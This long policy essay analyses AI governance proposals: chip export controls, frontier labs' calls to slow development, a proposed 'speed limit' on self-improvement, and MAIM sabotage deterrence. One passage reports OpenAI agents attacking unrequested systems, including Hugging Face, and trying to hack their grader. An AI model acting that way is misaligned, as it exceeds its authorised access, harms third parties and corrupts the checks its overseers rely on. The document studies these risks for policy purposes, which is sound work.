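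Export controls might even speed up American development. In a May analysis, CNAS (2026) found that American AI companies were short of compute and that chip manufacturing was the main bottleneck. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although older hardware usually gets cheaper. When chips are this scarce, one that Nvidia can't sell in China will probably go to another customer, and many of those customers are American AI developers.

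Some AI safety groups support the controls anyway. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act and cited the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, but left out its very wide range. Grunewald and Fist wrote their paper for CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the AI safety field. Someone who fears that a race with China would push every developer to cut corners could want a larger American lead to allow time for caution. Export controls can provide that time, but they don't require anyone to use it that way.

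Hardware that tracks exports could also help enforce an agreement to limit AI. Aarne, Fist and Withers list this as a later application, in which developers could credibly report very large training runs and governments could enforce the terms of a treaty. They add that governments need not use the features as soon as they are in the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, focuses on these broader uses. The purpose affects how the chip must be engineered. For export control, only the US government needs to trust the chip. But China would have little reason to accept the same chip as proof that American laboratories were keeping to a treaty, since an American company designed it and could have left itself a way around the checks.

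In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of CNAS projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could train frontier models with about a thousand times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Better algorithms could make that compute as effective as about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. Because of these algorithmic improvements, controls on compute can delay the spread of a given capability but are unlikely to prevent it indefinitely.

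### What their work implies for a government-led project

*Secure, Governable Chips* and Grunewald and Fist each make six recommendations, none of which would create a government AI developer like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged in 2024. We can infer little from this about what the writers think of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, because they were trying to solve other problems. But their research and that of their colleagues is relevant to whether such a project would be wise.

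Security is the strongest argument for a centralized government project. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights and describes five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. A developer at the highest level could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. This might be easier for a government project with cleared staff and guarded sites than for a company with a product to sell. But companies can take the same steps, and limiting where a model's weights are stored doesn't require limiting how many organizations build models.

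The chip shortage is a reason against a government project, or at least makes one more expensive. If factories can't make chips any faster, a new government developer could quickly build a frontier-sized cluster only by outbidding private companies for chips or taking over their supply, which would leave those companies with smaller clusters.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND offer a useful way to think about the wider stakes in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The five are a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, amateurs who gain the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. Mitre and Predd warn that a policy which helps with one problem can make another worse. A crash program run by the US government fits that description. It might secure a decisive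 weapon before China could, and it would also give China a reason to race harder or to attack the program before it succeeded. (Other RAND researchers have criticized MAIM, the proposal to build a deterrence regime out of exactly that threat of sabotage.)

Operating licenses would make a centralized AI project easier to impose, because a government that controlled the licenses could shut down every competing training run by declining to renew them.

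## What the frontier labs ask for

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that companies should slow the advance of frontier AI. They mostly ask for pacing, in which several companies would keep building at a controlled speed while outsiders check their work. OpenAI, in an early statement, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in interviews, have also raised the idea of a joint international project, but only as something for governments to take up.

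### How Anthropic came to ask for a slowdown

Anthropic's position is the most detailed, and it changed a great deal within a year. Dario Amodei set it out in four essays. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI development untenable. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists his remedies as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules.

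By June, Amodei wanted binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes, which a regulator can keep on the ground. He proposed that qualified outsiders be required to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei explained that he had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have imposed pointless rules while missing the real dangers. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay, so the company and its chief executive agreed on this point.

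Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

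He also answered his own earlier objection to slowing down. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study how they go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

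His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
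3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and it also complements chip monitoring. Shavit's snapshots could show that a training run took place and how large it was, but not easily whether an AI model had designed it. An assessor who sits in on the lab's meetings might find that out.

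The plan also keeps compute controls, mainly to hold China back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, restated the third step as cooperating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports all three chip bills now before Congress, including the Chip Security Act. Asking a country to cooperate while trying to deny it the technology creates an obvious tension. Amodei thinks slowing down is possible only because of the American lead.

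### The speed limit and the rest of the proposed law

In the November essay, Amodei also outlined a federal law with five principles. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that Anthropic has voluntarily started doing some version of most of it.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
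|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes reports on risks from its models |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers examine models, and can block releases and internal training | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
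| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access work inside each lab | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A new frontier model may not help improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy models past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

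The second row goes well beyond the June essay, in which the government could stop only a model's deployment. A power to stop training would also cover harm that a model does inside the company before customers can use it. Sastry and colleagues gave such harm as one reason to oversee development as well as use.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei doesn't object to companies using AI models to help write code and filter data, as they have for years. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its own successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to follow. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this. His proposed waiting period would draw a line somewhere between the two. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, but a qualified agency could make it much longer.

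A 14-day wait slows research more when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one, because researchers keep using the old model in the meantime. Suppose the old model makes them 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them twice as fast. The wait then delays progress by only about a day and a half. If the old model makes them twice as fast and the new one would make them ten times as fast, the delay is about 11 days. The rule therefore has the most effect during a sudden leap, when a pause would be most valuable, and little effect otherwise. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work, which gives that research a small head start.

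Fourteen days is still very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, calculated how much time such waits might add. If a runaway process took six generations of models to get beyond anyone's control, six waits would add 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happened during them. On the same assumption, the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to.

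Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that may be extended, and says they are enough to stop a new model from immediately starting on its successor. He also points out that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, from November to January. He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow.

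Anthropic accepted the delay without a promise from anyone else, even though it puts the company at some disadvantage. Earlier in the year it had taken a different position, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider public debate (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic now seems willing to give up weeks of its lead on its own, but not months.

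### Why Amodei opposes both a halt and a government takeover

Amodei distinguishes pacing from stopping, and in November he again called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

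His critics dispute that belief. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, summarizes it as the view that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The view is reasonable for today's systems, since safeguards prevent most of the harm, but nobody has tested it on AI much more capable than its makers. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. Slowing down helps if developers know roughly where the danger lies, but otherwise they should stop.

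Amodei is also wary of giving AI to the government. In the June essay he described how a state could use autonomous drones that never refuse an unlawful order, or AI that pieces together every citizen's private life from data anyone can buy. But he also compared powerful companies to the East India Company, which took on many state powers, and concluded that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." According to a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he said in a September television interview that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and that the government and the public needed a stake. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that he prefers joint governance to sole government control.

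In practice, the public's stake would be regulation. Under Anthropic's plan, any number of companies could build frontier AI if they passed the tests, and they would remain in private hands. A government agency, or testers it licensed, could refuse them approval. Abroad, the June essay proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, with each country keeping full authority over its own affairs. That coalition would still be far from a single project, though The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticizes its logic.

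Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like nuclear material that could go into a weapon. He said governments might then need more aggressive measures, but did not specify them.

### Does pacing mainly help Anthropic?

Anthropic was a leading company and about to sell shares to the public when it asked the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to postpone the share sale. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is harsher, describing the slowdown as a moat to keep competitors out.

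The moat argument is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Tests, audits and secure buildings cost money, and an established company can afford them more easily than a new one trying to reach the frontier. The speed limit would instead slow whoever has just trained the most capable model, and since the law would apply only near the frontier, a company well behind could keep going at full speed and catch up. Export controls probably do serve Anthropic's interests, because they leave more of the scarce chips for American developers and the cloud companies they rent from.

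Karpf's best criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers they work beside earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, they will depend on the company's money. He thinks they would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

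Amodei's proposed law would address the first half of that objection by making evaluators compulsory and giving official testers the power to block a model. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is also unfair, because the June essay had already called for a government veto. The question about pay is still open, and until Congress acts, Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access at any time.

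The evaluators' early work doesn't show how independent they are. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, examine its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That finding will alarm people who fear recursive self-improvement, but it might well attract investors. A report that damaged Anthropic commercially would be a better test of METR's independence.

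The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to pressure from investors. The week before Amodei announced a six-week delay, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. On the morning of the announcement, they rose about 8 percent, to $98.85. There was no sign that shareholders punished the company for the delay, so it may be able to slow down more than its caution suggests, although many things can move a share price in one morning.

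A more basic objection is that Anthropic speeds up the field by competing in it. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top," in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that leading the industry also accelerates it, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could have much the same influence from second place, it has less reason to be first, and could show this by waiting longer than 14 days.

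### OpenAI

In May 2023, long before Amodei's essays, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in "Governance of superintelligence" that the leading developers would need to coordinate. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They didn't choose between the two, although the first would leave one builder under government control and the second would leave all the companies in place.

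They also wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to inspect any developer above a certain level of capability or compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use would help make it workable. They opposed a halt, arguing that it would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

Altman's recent statements are closer to the speed limit than to the joint project. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post.

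Eleven days later Altman and Amodei spoke at the United Nations, where executives from three AI companies briefed the Security Council. Altman called for global standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, assessing their risks and keeping them under human oversight. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he told the council OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again. He also said that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong argument that people could control it. He warned of losing control of the future and of concentrating power. He said no single person, company or country should use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, even if that favored OpenAI.

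That second danger is an argument against a single project, or at least one run by a single country. That argument is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement, unless the governments in the joint project shared control of it very widely.

Altman also told the council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). According to 凤凰网, he said this applied even to a risk of 0.1 percent. Taken literally, this would require a halt, because nobody can show that training a more capable model carries no risk. Amodei's position, that developers can make the risks very small but never zero, is easier to reconcile with continuing to build. If Altman means something similar, he needs to say what level of risk would make OpenAI stop.

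A pacing agreement also needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI recently proposed one based on perplexity, and Amodei gives it credit for this, according to Parekh. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options. This measure has an advantage over a limit on training compute, which allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve. Its weakness is that later stages of training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text.

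OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt its promises. It did hold back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but that delayed the release, not the research. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval to release models would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind again for good reasons, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. But if OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic, as Karpf thinks, it also has a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown.

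Under OpenAI's proposals, the power to stop its AI development would, for now, remain mostly with OpenAI. Altman's promise to slow down leaves the decision with the company, and governments would need to adopt and enforce the global standards he proposes.

### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has gone further than any other head of a frontier lab in calling for a joint project. In interviews in 2025 he proposed three international bodies. In the first, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, researchers from many countries would collaborate on the last steps toward AGI as safely as possible. The second, similar to the IAEA, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The third, a kind of technical United Nations, would let many countries decide how to use and deploy the results.

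Hassabis's plan seems to be for one shared project alongside others that an authority monitors, because the second body would have nothing to inspect if nobody else were building AI. How centralized this would be depends on whether Google and its competitors could keep training their own frontier models. The comparison with CERN doesn't settle this, because no companies were competing to build particle colliders.

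The three bodies would also separate jobs that a national project might combine. Different people would build AGI and inspect it, and neither group would decide alone how to use it. This would help guard against concentrated power, but governments would have to set up three organizations at once, and they can't yet agree on much less ambitious rules.

Within hours of Amodei's call to slow down, Hassabis also agreed with it, according to both Trent and Parekh. But Google DeepMind has since been using AI to improve AI, the process that Amodei most wants to slow. Constantin reports that on November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on that process, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis had not promised to avoid self-improvement.

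Google would give up a lot in a true joint project. It designs its own AI chips and depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do, and a shared laboratory would erode that advantage. Hassabis proposes one anyway, which is some evidence that he means it. However, the proposal requires nothing of Google until governments act on it, whereas Google could start a waiting period like Anthropic's tomorrow.

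### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers have said less. According to Parekh, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, also agreed with Amodei within hours in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the large developers, disagreed.

Microsoft's most detailed statement came in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, then head of its AI division, promised to build a "humanist superintelligence" with limits on how independently it could act. The statement addresses what kind of AI a company should build, but not how many companies should build it.

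Musk signed the 2023 letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months, and founded xAI a few months later. His support for a slowdown has not been a good predictor of his actions. SpaceX also earns money by renting computing power to Anthropic, so it has an interest in its competitor's continued growth.

Meta is closer to opposing centralization. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and contrasted this with others in the industry who would direct it centrally. But he was describing who should use AI, and billions of people could use AI built by a single company. His letter implied that Meta would remain one of several private builders and would decide which of its own models were too risky to publish.

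### What the White House Accord requires

Most of these companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not an agreement about systems far better than humans.

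Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Nvidia agreed even though Huang, its chief executive, opposed Amodei's call to slow down. Its agreement is easier to understand because a company could form a safety team and hire an auditor while training models as fast as it liked.

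Amodei writes that the steps advocated in the accord are similar to embedding evaluators. How similar they are depends on what access the auditors get. An auditor who reviews documents once a year would probably not learn that a lab had used a new model to design the next one, while an evaluator who works there every day might. Karpf's question about money also applies here, since each company will hire its own auditor. An auditor who finds a serious problem can only recommend a delay, because the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to impose one.

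## Mutual assured AI malfunction as an alternative to a single project

The labs' proposals leave open who could stop a company or country that refused to slow down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival governments could do so by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for world dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

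### Why states might threaten sabotage

The argument is that a government would have reason to stop a rival that was about to build superintelligence, even without knowing whether the rival could control it. If the rival could control the system, it might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the system could endanger every country.

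Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without humans. They also think rivals can easily find and damage today's large AI projects. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and most labs protect their secrets poorly against foreign spies. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but the time and effort would put it behind its competitors.

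The threatened responses escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities unrelated to AI. A state would normally start with the mildest response, to show its alarm and give the rival a chance to back down. "Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that if every government expects such responses, none can safely bid for dominance.

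Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and think it could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months matters little at today's pace but could become enormous during a recursion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, but they worry that a rival might start a war because it believed AI could.

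There is little sign yet that Beijing holds that belief. Mazarr's early 2026 RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

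MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which has confused the debate. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimated how likely the forecast is to come true. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give the forecast about a 25 percent chance of coming true. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but the whole forecast can be unlikely even if every step is fairly likely.

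### What the authors want instead of a Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, came out a few months after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The three objected that such a plan assumes rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or a risk of human extinction, without trying to prevent it. They argued that China would more likely respond with sabotage or a faster program of its own, leaving the United States less secure, and that a single national project would give saboteurs one obvious target.

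They don't rely on a voluntary halt either, because wary governments would not accept one without a way to detect and stop violations. Their own strategy has three parts, which depend on compute monitoring to different degrees:

- **Deterrence** is MAIM itself. It requires each state to know roughly what its rivals are doing in their large data centers. Spies would provide this at first, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections and checks on chips' locations could later supplement them.
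- **Nonproliferation** means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' weights. This part depends on monitoring the most.
- **Competitiveness** means keeping up with rivals, for example by securing a supply of chips and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces. It needs hardly any monitoring.

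The first two parts conflict over security. Delaney points out that MAIM requires rivals to see into each other's projects, so its supporters should not want AI companies to reach the highest of the five security levels that RAND researchers defined. But nonproliferation requires better protection of model weights. A company could perhaps keep terrorists out while remaining open to a great power's spies, but those spies could then steal the model as well as watch it.

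MAIM would let any number of private companies in either country keep building frontier AI, but a foreign government prepared to use force would hold a veto. Only an attempted recursion would expose a country's developers to sabotage, whether they were six private companies or a single government laboratory.

The threat of sabotage might indirectly push governments toward more control, though. One reckless company could provoke an attack on its country, so a government that took MAIM seriously would want the power to stop its own companies, perhaps through licensing. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends putting data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. If governments ordered companies to move there, the result would resemble chip consolidation.

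### When the threat deters, and when it fails

Suppose that Arvenia, the invented country with six AI companies, has a rival called Belmark and is considering a bid for dominance. Staying out is worth 0 to Arvenia, winning is worth 100, and a bid that Belmark stops is worth −40 because of wasted investment and damage. If *p* is the chance that Belmark stops the bid, the bid's expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 100 − 140*p*. This is negative only when *p* is above about 71 percent, so Belmark's threat deters Arvenia only if Belmark is at least that likely to stop the bid.

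To stop the bid, Belmark has to notice it, act before Arvenia finishes, and carry out an attack that works. Multiplying the three chances gives *p*.

| Arvenia's project | Belmark notices | Belmark acts in time | The attack works | *p* | Value of the bid to Arvenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible and slow | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | −14 |
| Hidden | 50% | 95% | 90% | 43% | +40 |
| Dispersed over many sites | 95% | 95% | 40% | 36% | +49 |
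| Finished very quickly | 95% | 30% | 90% | 26% | +64 |

The threat deters only the first project, and the dispersed one is probably the most dangerous for both countries. If Belmark would lose 100 by being dominated, and the risk of retaliation gives an attack an expected loss of 30, Belmark should attack whenever it has more than a 30 percent chance of success. At 40 percent it would attack, and Arvenia would expect this and bid for dominance anyway, so the threat would fail to prevent a conflict even though it was credible.

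The example also assumes that Arvenia is safe if it stays out. Suppose instead that Arvenia thinks Belmark has a 50 percent chance of winning with a secret project unless Arvenia wins first, and that Arvenia would lose 100 if Belmark won. The chance of being stopped would then have to exceed 79 percent to deter Arvenia, and even the visible project's chance would be close to that threshold.

The assumed loss of 40 from a failed bid also matters a great deal. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. The loss from a failed bid would then be close to 0, and Arvenia would bid unless Belmark was practically certain to stop it. Belmark could make up for this by threatening much broader attacks. If Arvenia stood to lose 400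 from a failed bid, a 20 percent chance of being stopped would deter it, but Belmark would be threatening a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centers, other governments would also have clear evidence of its intentions. Delay and warning are real benefits, but *Superintelligence Strategy* had promised that the threat would deter every state from trying.

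### Where the red line would be

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI published the essay, but it gives only his own views. He considers the main problem to be the lack of a clear red line that rivals could monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react, because the same AIs could go very quickly from writing ordinary software to designing a decisive weapon.

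A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Moving the line back to the training of models that could do AI research doesn't solve this. A model trained to program well will probably be good at AI research too, and its developers can't predict exactly how good. They can also improve it considerably after the main training run ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Talks between governments could make the line clearer over time, and a mild act of sabotage could warn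 a rival that it had gone too far.

The comparison to cyberattacks only partly helps the case for mutual assured AI malfunction. Everyone would notice if a country lost electricity, but companies automate research gradually. METR could measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside the company when people had stopped directing the research.

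Abecassis would set the threshold for an attack much earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers enough compute to train a frontier model. Both are easier to detect than a change in how a company does research. But threatening to attack at that point would prevent advanced AI altogether, so MAIM would become a halt that governments back with force.

### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

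Even a clear line would be of little use if rivals couldn't tell when someone had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and order sabotage. Or they might overlook a new kind of model that needed few chips, and do nothing while China pulled ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a strong model built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used.

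Arnold thinks that chips and data centers are useful but incomplete signs of progress, and that spies would also have to track algorithms, data, talent and energy. At least a dozen American labs were building frontier models when he wrote, so China would have a lot to watch. American spies would have fewer leaks to work with, because Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Spying could also make things worse, since an agent who can judge how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably steal what the lab has learned.

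*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as a way to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it won't see them until inspections begin. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but he thinks governments would resist that kind of blackmail.

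Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They argue that racing to superintelligence creates this problem with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to agree on inspections. This is fair if governments would attack alarming AI projects anyway. If governments would otherwise tolerate these projects, a doctrine of sabotage could lead them to attack because of an intelligence error that would have done no harm. Delaney's estimate of a 60 percent chance of Chinese sabotage leaves a substantial chance that China would tolerate such a project.

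### Would the threat prevent a war or start one?

Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple model of this, in which a first strike has a chance *π* of disarming the other side. The attacker gains *V* if the strike works, suffers damage *D* if it doesn't, and loses *I* either way. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *π* at 1 percent, *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, *V* would have to be more than 100,000, a hundred times the damage from retaliation. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a winner who controls the technology dominates everyone else, and the loser cannot retaliate.

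Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what makes MAD stable. Radar can detect a missile launch and show where it came from, but a state may not know who sabotaged its data center. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They say its purpose is to disrupt a project before anyone has won, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A developer who expects sabotage may be deterred without knowing which country would do it. But an anonymous attacker can't easily communicate a red line, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

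The target could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 US policy under which the US might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If such threats deter as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project too.

The RAND commentators doubted that either country could carry out the threat. As Mazarr recounts, they thought neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that developers could usually restore a damaged model from a saved copy. In war games he has seen, the two powers sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's data centers far more fragile than these objections imply. The disagreement depends mainly on how many sites a saboteur would have to hit, and companies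 are adding more sites.

Rehman and colleagues also feared that each side would watch the other's AI so anxiously that it would misread ordinary events, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race would create the same fears, and that agreed steps of escalation would give leaders options short of war. They also deny that sabotage is coercive, because they think the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance. That might justify an attack morally, but it would not make the attack less likely to lead to war.

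### Proposals from 2026

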